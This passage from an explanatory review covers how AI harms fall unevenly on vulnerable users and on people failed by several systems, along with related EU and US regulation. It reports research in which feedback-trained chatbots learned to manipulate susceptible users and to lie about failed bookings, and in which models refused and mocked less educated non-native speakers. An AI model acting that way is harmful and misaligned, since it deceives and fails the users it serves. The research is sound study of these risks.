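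The results are more useful for judging how safe the answers are than for choosing a model. GPT-5 scores highest, Gemini second and Claude third in both subjects, with or without a profile and at every level of vulnerability. The drop for highly vulnerable users is also similar across models, between 1.8 and 2.2 points.

Part of that drop may come from the judge's instructions. In the version with profiles, the judge may score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with low vulnerability. If the judge always took the point off, removing the instruction would leave a drop of about 0.8 to 1.2 points. Kempermann and colleagues treat the consistency across three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. However, the same judge scored all six cases under the same instruction, so a bias in the judge could also produce consistent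 results. The researchers acknowledge that no clinicians or financial advisers checked the scores, and warn against relying on the exact numbers.

### What users disclose

Real users often mention their circumstances, which could let the model adjust its advice. The second experiment therefore added one, three or five facts from each profile to the question. Ten professionals per theme ranked the 14 characteristics by their relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they were to mention each one. The two groups' top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 items in health and 3.75 in finance, so the users said they would mention most of what the professionals considered important.

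Disclosure helped the most vulnerable users. When the prompt included five facts about the user, the average gap between the judge's scores with and without the full profile fell from 1.88 to 0.71 points for Gemini's financial advice and from 2.22 to 1.44 for Claude's health advice. Kempermann and colleagues call the effect minimal and emphasize that a gap of about one point remains. But the judge may deduct one point for high vulnerability, so the experiment cannot show how much danger is left after users explain their situation.

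The experiment may also overstate how much people reveal. Participants said what they would share, which can differ from what they actually share. Someone hiding an eating disorder from her family may well leave it out of a question about dieting.

### A tail made of prompts

Other researchers have tried to improve on the average by looking at a model's worst answers. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 11 models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, with each type of harm $h_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined risk of an answer is

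$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} \ln(1-h_i),$$

apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. An answer that scores 0.5 for bias and 0.2 for each of the others has a risk of 1.36. The main result for each model is its expected shortfall at the 95% level, which is the average risk of its worst 45 or so answers.

Abhishek and colleagues' own table of results does not support their conclusions that models differ much more in these tails than in their averages, and that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their tails. The first row below compares the safest and riskiest models, and the others compare models with similar averages.

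| Models compared | Average risk | Expected shortfall, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B | 0.158 and 2.154 | 1.689 and 8.397 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.449 and 0.463 | 3.782 and 3.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B | 0.560 and 0.589 | 3.868 and 3.895 |
| DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large | 1.296 and 1.322 | 5.735 and 5.988 |

From the safest model to the riskiest, the average rises about fourteenfold and the tail only fivefold. The tails cover a wider absolute range, 6.7 units against 2.0 for the averages, but every tail figure is larger to begin with. Models with similar averages have tails within about 8% of each other. Wherever one model's tail is at least twice another's, its average is at least 2.8 times as high. Ranking the 11 models by tail instead of average only swaps Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

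Even when the tail agrees with the average, it shows how bad the worst answers are, but this tail is taken over prompts, so it does not show whether the same people receive those answers. Suppose 100 users each ask two models 20 questions, and 100 of each model's 2,000 answers are seriously harmful. The first model gives every user one harmful answer, and the second gives all 100 to five users. If a harmful answer has a loss of 1 and any other answer has a loss of 0, both models have an average loss of 0.05 and an expected shortfall of 1 over the worst 5% of answers. To distinguish them, an evaluator has to average each user's losses first. The expected shortfall over the worst 5% of users is then 0.05 for the first model and 1 for the second.

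SHARP's tests include no users, so it cannot average over them. Some of its prompts mention particular social groups, but the person asking a question may not be the person it is about. Abhishek and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee fairness across a population. They also caution that a model can get a low risk score by refusing to answer, and that two of the judges were among the models tested.

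### Crises among a small share of users

The most detailed public figures on vulnerable users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at the time at 800 million, which turns small percentages into large numbers of people:

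| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes when it makes the same conversion, so adding them would count some people twice. The figures cover people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Detection is imprecise because such conversations are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false alarms among 800 million people.

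Tests on ordinary users would almost entirely miss this group. A random sample of 901 ChatGPT messages would have about a 9% chance of including at least one that showed signs of psychosis or mania. Harm to such a small group would also barely affect expected shortfall over users, unless the tail were just as narrow. If a model caused a loss of 1 to every user who showed signs of suicidal planning and no loss to anyone else, the expected shortfall over the worst-off 5% of users would be only 0.03.

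OpenAI tests conversations about self-harm and suicide separately. On more than 1,000 of them, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. Clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can measure success.

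### Training that singles out susceptible users

The failures described so far are mostly accidents, in which a model gives ordinary advice to someone it does not suit. But training can also teach a model to treat susceptible people worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies the effects of training a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

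The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation such as drug use. Most rated sound advice highly. A minority, whose background described them as gullible or too dependent on the therapist, gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model toward the answers users had liked and away from those they had disliked.

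The model learned to encourage the susceptible users and to go on giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when only 2% of users were susceptible, and also when the background did not say outright that they were gullible. If $q$ is the susceptible share, training maximizes

$$(1-q)\,E[\text{rating} \mid \text{other users}] + q\,E[\text{rating} \mid \text{susceptible users}].$$

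A model that can distinguish the two kinds of user can raise each term separately. The best answer for a susceptible user then does not depend on $q$, though a smaller $q$ gives the model fewer examples of such users to learn from.

When 2% of users were susceptible, standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change, as the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in a flight-booking task the chatbot stopped lying that a failed booking had succeeded and turned to another deception, nudging users to doubt whether they wanted to travel.

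Reporting satisfaction separately for vulnerable users would not have revealed the harm, because they were the ones who liked the harmful answers. An evaluator has to measure harm independently of what users say they want.

Williams and colleagues had to invent the users' reactions because they did not test real people. They argue that the result matters if even a small share of real users would reward harmful answers. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

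### Accuracy and safety by education, language and age

A model can also serve some people worse without any such incentive. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, presented at a conference in January 2026, placed a short biography of the user before each factual question. According to MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate when the biography described someone who had little formal education or was not a native English speaker, and accuracy fell most when both were true.

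Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, against 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. A test that counts only harmful content could record those extra refusals as an improvement. Of the refusals to less educated users, 43.7% contained condescending or mocking language, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) did not measure effects on actual users. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other two models from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current models.

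Newer evidence on language shows a smaller gap. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (*Lost in Translation*, 2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at several levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. Moving up one step on a four-step scale for one aspect of fluency, such as spelling or the development of ideas, raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. Using a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21 points.

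A user at the bottom of the scale on one aspect therefore loses between 0.12 and 0.42 points compared with a user at the top. Zhou and colleagues compare this loss to using a much less capable model. Part of the gap may have little to do with English, however, because one of the two aspects that mattered most was how fully the prompt developed its ideas, and a vague request gets a worse answer in any language.

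Safeguards also vary by language, and general ability does not fully explain the difference. Across ten leading models in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), accuracy on a general knowledge test was 89.2% in English and 87.7% in Spanish. Attempts to make the models produce harmful content succeeded 34.5% of the time in English and 48.3% in Spanish. These results cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the country in each scenario. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human ratings, found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

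Telling a model that the user is a child makes its answers safer. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Hinting that the speaker was a child raised safety scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the child's age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a test for Chinese teenagers, found failures in even the best of 13 models. Older people have received less attention. *GrandGuard* (2026) lists 50 types of risk for them and notes that earlier research mostly studied whether chatbots were useful to older adults, not whether they were safe.

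Revealing a vulnerability can help or hurt a user. A child who states their age gets more careful answers, but GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 gave less accurate answers to people whose biographies mentioned little schooling.

### Stereotyped personas

Most of these studies rely on personas, invented users whom the tester describes to the model or the judge. The results depend on how the tester conveys the persona. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of signalling age, gender or race to seven models. Four of them stated the characteristic outright or used a typical name, in either the developer's instructions or the user's message. The other two used earlier conversations, written by real people or by a language model.

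The six methods gave broadly similar results across more than 10 million responses, but they could give conflicting answers on whether a model treated two groups differently. Explicit statements produced more bias than subtler cues. Few users state their race or gender before asking a question, so tests that rely on such statements may exaggerate the unfairness people encounter. Weeber and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from a single cue.

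Personas written by language models can also be stereotyped. Weeber and colleagues cite research showing that this happens because the models overuse racial markers and culturally coded language. A chatbot could pass a test that uses such personas and still fail the people they are meant to represent. Professionals wrote the profiles for *Safe for Whom?*, but they were imagining clients too. A profile that combines poverty, illness and isolation can make vulnerability look more obvious than it usually is.

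Testing with real people avoids relying on invented users but takes far more work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), about 9,000 people asked 14,000 questions in Nepali. Of the accurate answers, 84.4% had some other shortcoming that an accuracy score would have missed. Staff explained the system to participants at workshops and may have influenced their questions. Covering many combinations of age, income and health this way would also be limited by sample size, as in any test of many groups.

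### Profiling and privacy

A chatbot that adapts its answers to vulnerable users has to identify them first. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reviews evidence that language models can infer personal characteristics from social media posts almost as well as people can. But in one study, a small Llama model asked to guess users' race from their conversations mostly answered "White" unless they had stated otherwise. Profiling can therefore intrude on people's privacy and still misjudge those it is supposed to protect. Even accurate profiles are risky, since the chatbots in the feedback experiment used the same kind of information to select users to manipulate.

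Evaluation needs much less personal data than adaptation does. In *Safe for Whom?*, the judge saw an invented profile and the chatbot did not, so nobody had to collect a real person's medical history. Evaluators who want to weight the results do need to know roughly how many users resemble each profile. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) recommend that companies deploying these models disclose information about their users and test how the system treats them. They also warn that transparency can do harm if it reveals sensitive information. Disclosing totals for broad groups would carry less of this risk than disclosing individual conversations, but it would hide people with rare combinations of problems.

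Developers can also use the results to improve the answer that everyone gets. They could move the warning about eating disorders from the end of the dieting advice to the beginning, and put credit card debt first in the inheritance advice. Neither change requires any information about Aisha or James, and other readers lose only a few seconds. Where no single answer is safe for everyone, the chatbot can ask a question before it replies. This delays people who didn't need the question but lets each user decide what to reveal.

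## Failures that fall on the same people across systems

Someone who gets a bad result from one system can often try another, as when a job seeker applies to several employers or a patient asks for a second opinion. This helps only if the second system does not fail the same people as the first. Testing each system separately cannot show whether two systems fail the same people, even if the results are reported by group.

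### The failure matrix

Suppose three employers screen the same five applicants, all equally good, and each wrongly rejects one of them. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) records such results in a failure matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each system. An entry is 1 if the system fails that person and 0 if it doesn't. The matrix resembles a loss table, with systems in place of states of the world. The two possible matrices below show the entries for the three employers side by side.

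| | Same person rejected three times | Three people rejected once each |
|---|---|---|
| Farah | 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 |
| Grace | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Hana | 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| Ivan | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Jonas | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

Every employer has an error rate of 20% in both matrices. Reporting the rates by sex does not distinguish the matrices either, since in both of them each employer wrongly rejects one of the three women and neither of the men. An error rate depends on a single column, so moving a 1 up or down that column leaves the rate unchanged. An auditor has to read along Farah's row to see that she has nowhere left to apply.

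A systemic failure occurs when every system fails the same person. The systemic failure rate is the share of people this happens to, which is 20% in the first matrix and zero in the second. Toups and colleagues single out this rate because losing one's only acceptance usually does much more harm than dropping from two acceptances to one.

### Comparison with chance

Inaccurate systems will sometimes fail the same person by coincidence. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore divide the observed rate by the rate that independent failures would produce:

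$$H = \frac{\text{systemic failure rate}}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_k},$$

where $f_i$ is the failure rate of system $i$. In the example, independent failures would give 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. $H$ is therefore 25 if all three employers reject Farah, and 0 if they reject three different people. A value above 1 indicates outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people get bad results everywhere more often than chance would predict.

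$H$ does not measure how many people suffer, so an assessor also needs the systemic failure rate. If three systems all failed the same 1% of people, $H$ would be 10,000, although the systemic failure rate would be a twentieth of the rate in Farah's case.

One suspected cause is algorithmic monoculture, a term Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan introduced in 2021 for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out fields planted with a single crop. Bommasani and colleagues extend it to algorithms that share only some components. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. Training only a small final layer on top of the shared model led to more homogenization than retraining the whole model.

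### An audit of commercial systems

Toups and colleagues analyzed tests of nine commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three systems classified the sentiment of texts, three identified emotions in photographs of faces, and three recognized spoken commands. The table shows four of the eleven datasets tested, and its last two columns are calculated from the error rates.

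| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail | Expected by chance | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFNET (faces) | 28%, 32%, 36% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 5.6 |
| DIGIT (speech) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 4.9 |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | about 260 |

$H$ was about 3 or more in all eleven datasets. However, the rows of these matrices are recordings, photographs and texts, not people. If all three systems fail on a speaker's first recording, one or more of them may still succeed on the next.

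The tests ran every year from 2020 to 2022, so Toups and colleagues could also check who benefited when a system improved. Of the inputs that an improving system had previously got wrong, 27% had also defeated both of its rivals, but only about 10% of the corrections were on those inputs. Amazon's system, for example, got 303 more WAIMAI texts right in 2021 than in 2020, which lowered its error rate by 2.5 percentage points. It corrected 78 texts that all three systems had got wrong, but its new mistakes created another 78 systemic failures, so the total number did not change.

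Human experts can also fail on the same cases. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists made the same mistakes even more often, relative to chance, than two AI models did. But on the darkest skin, the two models failed on the same photographs 8.2 percentage points more often than chance predicted, and on the lightest skin, slightly less often than chance predicted. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin tone.

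### Shared flaws or hard cases

Systems can fail together simply because some cases are hard. Suppose two systems each have an error rate of 20%, with 40% on the harder half of cases and zero on the easier half. If their errors on the hard cases are independent, both will fail on 16% of those cases, which is 8% of the total. If their errors were independent across all cases, both would fail on only 4%, so $H$ is 2 although the systems share no flaw.

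Toups and colleagues doubt that difficult inputs explain all the shared failures in their audit. For difficulty alone to explain them, about a quarter of the inputs would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. The systems also failed together on some photographs that nearly all human annotators labelled the same way.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 exam questions. Once they allowed for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked independent because any question they all missed counted as hard. Agreement beyond chance reappeared as they added other companies' models. This method is therefore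 least able to detect monoculture when the models are most alike. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement, and they recommended checking results against several reasonable baselines.

When every system fails someone, the harm is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. Training on different data may fix a flaw the systems share, but it will not make a blurred photograph legible.

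### Language models that make the same mistakes

Comparing which wrong answers models choose gives more information than counting joint failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both missed a question with three wrong options, they picked the same one 60% of the time on average. Random choice would give 33%. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement may occur because certain wrong answers are unusually tempting.

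The pattern also appears in newer medical tests. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases, and all seven failed the same 11. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. The set also included 11 multiple-choice cases, and in nine of them most of the systems chose the same wrong option. These results show that a patient with an unusual condition could consult several systems, get the same wrong plan from most of them and take the agreement as confirmation. Because the benchmark consists of unusual cases, it does not show how often this would happen in ordinary care.

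### Shared algorithms in hiring

The best evidence on real people comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened between 2018 and 2022 by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models compared their play with that of an employer's current staff. The vendor used 555 models for 1,746 positions and reused each applicant's game results for 330 days.

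Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got none. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Even the least successful person in a sample of 939 would have passed 52 of the 495 models in the simulation.

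Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, total rejection was about as common as expected by chance. But the researchers had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Some of the excess at pymetrics may therefore reflect these differences, which the study could not measure.

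Pooling the vendor's results also hid racial gaps. Overall, the models recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants, above the 80% threshold that US regulators use. When positions were assessed separately, 10.6% of them fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

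Language models may make such exclusion more common. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models from different companies to choose between two candidates for a job. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. Models choosing by independent coin tosses would exclude about 1% of candidates. The figure was 5.6% for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 17.3% after the further training that turns them into assistants.

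Most of that rise came from the models paying more attention to skills and experience after the extra training, so they agreed more about who was better qualified. But when Bone and colleagues varied the name and graduation date on otherwise identical profiles, the trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, a gap that qualifications cannot explain.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

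Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that sharing an algorithm need not leave more people out of work. If the three employers in the first example have one job each and all use the same ranking, they hire the top three of the five applicants. The other two end up jobless, but two would also be jobless if each employer had its own ranking.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared ranking need not leave the same two people jobless every year, because a good algorithm updates its ranking as people gain experience. They add that separate algorithms can also pass over the same person repeatedly. A shared algorithm also has some advantages for applicants. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when firms shared a model, because several employers wanted them. Applying to 30 firms instead of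 one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all firms used the same model, but raised it about sevenfold when firms chose at random. People without time to send many applications were therefore at less of a disadvantage under the shared model.

The argument is strong for jobs because hiring one person leaves one fewer place for everyone else. It does not apply to medical diagnosis or speech recognition, where a correct result for one person takes nothing from anyone else. For example, no other patient benefits when seven systems miss the same fracture.

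### Variety, lotteries and their cost

Having decision-makers use different models may do little to keep failures from falling on the same people, because the available models may be too similar. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With a varied mix of language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of that 20% may have been poor candidates. When firms competed to hire, they did best with the newest model from each AI company, and worse with a more varied mix that included weaker models. Convergence is even harder to prevent among models that work together. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that neither mixing models nor adding randomness to their answers reduced the risks of agents converging on the same behavior.

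Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with one dataset can produce models that fail different people. Training each model on a separate part of the data makes the models' errors independent. If each model has a 20% chance of failing a certain person, three such models have a 0.8% chance of all failing that person. But each of the three learns from a third of the data, so keeping the original accuracy takes three times as much data. Retraining on the same data with fresh randomness needs no extra data, and works if the error came from chance events during training.

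Retraining does not help if the data leave somebody out. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career path. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including no such applicant, and every model trained on it may then reject people like that. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid a problem of this kind.

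Pooling judgments can improve accuracy. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, firms hired the best candidates when they shared a score that averaged many independent assessments. They did slightly worse when each firm used its own assessment, and worst when all of them relied on a single one. Averaging loses much of its advantage if the assessments share errors. When a shared system underrates someone, the mistake can also go undiscovered because no firm hires that person. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

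Employers could also randomize. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose lotteries that give people with stronger claims better chances. Choosing by lottery among five equally good applicants doesn't lower the quality of an employer's hires, and if all three employers hold their own lottery, Farah's risk of being rejected by all three falls from 100% to 0.8%.

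When applicants have unequal scores, a lottery makes it less likely that the same person is rejected everywhere, but it lowers the average score of those chosen. If three employers each interview one of two people, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, always picking the higher score gives the second person no interviews. A lottery in proportion to the scores gives that person a 40% chance with each employer, so their risk of getting no interviews falls to 22%. The average score of the people interviewed drops from 0.9 to 0.78, and the stronger applicant now has a 6% risk of getting no interviews. The true loss is smaller if the scores are unreliable, and Jain and colleagues argue that many forms of randomization reduce accuracy only slightly. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a lottery when one applicant is clearly better qualified.

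*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) favors deliberate variation where homogenization is a greater worry than arbitrary decisions, but notes that the public remains skeptical of intentional randomness. Such variation may suit interview screening, where many applicants are nearly tied. It does not suit diagnosis, because a patient gains nothing from a randomly chosen answer. A hospital would do better to look for a second system, or a doctor, that succeeds on the cases where its first system fails. It can do this by testing the options on the same cases and comparing their rows in the failure matrix.

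## Whether official AI evaluation should track the distribution of harm

Hospitals that compare two AI systems patient by patient usually do so voluntarily. Official rules on AI mostly concern the size of a risk and cover who bears it in separate clauses, if at all. The European Union's AI Act goes further than most, but its main duties on who bears the risk have not yet taken effect.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

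The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of products such as medical devices, or systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text on risk management, requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups.

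Article 9 sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk and does not specify whether to measure risk for the average person or the most exposed one. In deployment D of the insulin system, the 50 kidney patients would plausibly count as a vulnerable group. The ten victims in deployment B have nothing in common except that they use old glucose sensors, so a provider could consider every vulnerable group and still miss them. The duty to assess each hazard separately protects them better, because misreading the sensor is a hazard of its own.

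Article 27 comes closer to requiring a report of harm by group. According to RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, it applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organizations that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must name the categories of people it is likely to affect and the specific harms each might suffer. They must also describe human oversight and arrangements for complaints. The assessment can be a written description without error rates or probabilities, and it goes to a supervisory authority rather than to the people it describes. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, has called for clear and consistent guidance on these assessments.

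The Act addresses distribution in most detail where it deals with which systems to cover. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* requires the European Commission to consider several factors before adding a use to the high-risk list, including whether the harm could fall disproportionately on one group, whether people can realistically opt out, and whether age, poverty or lack of knowledge puts them in a weak position. These factors help decide whether the duties apply, but not how a provider should score a system once they do.

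The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties because the technical standards were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
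| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Public bodies are the main organizations that must carry out impact assessments, so on Cooley's reading much of Article 27 could have little effect until 2030.

General-purpose models have separate rules. Raman and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for these models focuses on serious incidents and malfunctions rather than the combined effect of many biased answers.

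### The retreat in US federal policy

The main federal guidance in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary. The 2023 version includes fairness, with harmful bias managed, among the features of trustworthy AI. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which now carries a notice that it is being revised.

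The government also retreated from a legal test that depends on the distribution of harm. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that applies the same rule to everyone can still be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others without good enough justification. The 80% threshold for comparing hiring rates is a rough screen for such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its regulations for organizations that receive federal money.

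Congress wrote the disparate impact test for employment into civil rights law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. A rejected applicant can therefore still sue an employer over a screening model. But the applicant has to show a pattern across many people whose records the employer holds, and showing that was easier for a federal investigator.

### Weights in government appraisal

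Governments have more experience with distribution in cost-benefit analysis. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analyzing regulations, to let agencies weight costs and benefits by income. The suggested weight on a dollar was

$$w = \left(\frac{\text{median income}}{\text{income of the person affected}}\right)^{1.4}.$$

The 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the US budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, allowed agencies to weight losses by income. A dollar lost by someone on half the median income would count as $2.64, and a dollar lost by someone on twice the median would count as 38 cents. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe distributional effects separately but offers no weights. The UK Treasury's guide to appraisal, the Green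 Book, allows the same kind of weighting. Its 2022 edition used an exponent of 1.3, which makes a dollar lost by someone on half the median income count as $2.46.

The weights can reverse a decision. Suppose a city uses an AI system to check benefit claims. The system saves each of 100,000 households on the median income $20 in taxes, a total of $2 million. It also wrongly stops payments to 100 families on half the median income, who lose $10,000 each, a total of $1 million. The unweighted analysis shows a net benefit of $1 million. With the American weights, the families' loss counts as $2.64 million, so the analysis shows a net loss, as it does with the British weights.

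These weights reflect only the diminishing value of money, with no extra moral priority for the worse off. They suit small changes in income, but $10,000 is a large part of a poor family's budget, so even $2.64 million probably understates the harm. Deaths need separate treatment, because a uniform value per death already stops rich people's lives from counting for more. Applying the same weight to a uniform value of $10 million would value the death of someone on half the median income at $26 million.

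### Risk regulation as a value choice

Lawmakers make a moral choice when they decide to regulate AI by managing its risks, before anyone chooses the weights in a risk measure. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, argues that this decision already assumes that people should use the technology and that its faults can be fixed. Risk regulation tries to increase benefits and reduce harm across a population. It usually relies on an expert agency rather than courts, and it does not aim to give redress to each injured person.

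Kaminski accepts that risk regulation suits AI in some ways. AI's harms are often widespread and hard to trace to a cause, and many are still only risks, which makes lawsuits difficult. But agencies struggle with harms that are hard to quantify, and injuries to dignity, autonomy or equality are hard to weigh in a cost-benefit analysis. Kaminski would combine risk regulation with stronger precautions and with liability, and warns against relying too heavily on impact assessments. Others, including Alessandro Mantelero in a 2022 book that Kaminski cites, think risk regulation can protect human rights.

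The criticism applies to distribution-sensitive measures too. A health service that ranks deployments A, B, C and D by any formula will always find a winner, although it might do better to deploy none of them. Suppose that nurses currently set the doses by hand, and that every patient then has a 1.5% risk of a fatal error. Adding this option, and two mixtures of manual and automated dosing, changes the comparison:

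| | Expected deaths | Patients whose risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| Manual dosing for everyone | 15 | 0 |
| A: 1% risk for everyone | 10 | 0 |
| B: ten sensor wearers die | 10 | 10 |
| C: 1% chance that everyone dies | 10 | 0 |
| D: 20% risk for 50 kidney patients | 10 | 50 |
| B, with manual dosing for sensor wearers | 0.15 | 0 |
| D, with manual dosing for kidney patients | 0.75 | 0 |

Each of the four deployments saves five lives on average compared with manual dosing. Keeping the kidney patients on manual dosing in D would save more than nine additional lives, because the system is harmless to everyone else. Even a utilitarian who cares only about the number of deaths, and uses no formula that favors equality, therefore has reason to find out who is dying. The concentrated harms in B and D are the easiest to prevent. Deployment A's harms can't be prevented this way, because nobody can identify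 the victims in advance.

### Compensation and consent

Official analysis often approves a policy if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, a test Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. The benefit-checking system passes because each of the 100,000 households could give up $10 of its $20 saving to fully compensate the 100 families. But the test does not require anyone to pay this compensation, and a city that bought the system to save money may be reluctant to pay it.

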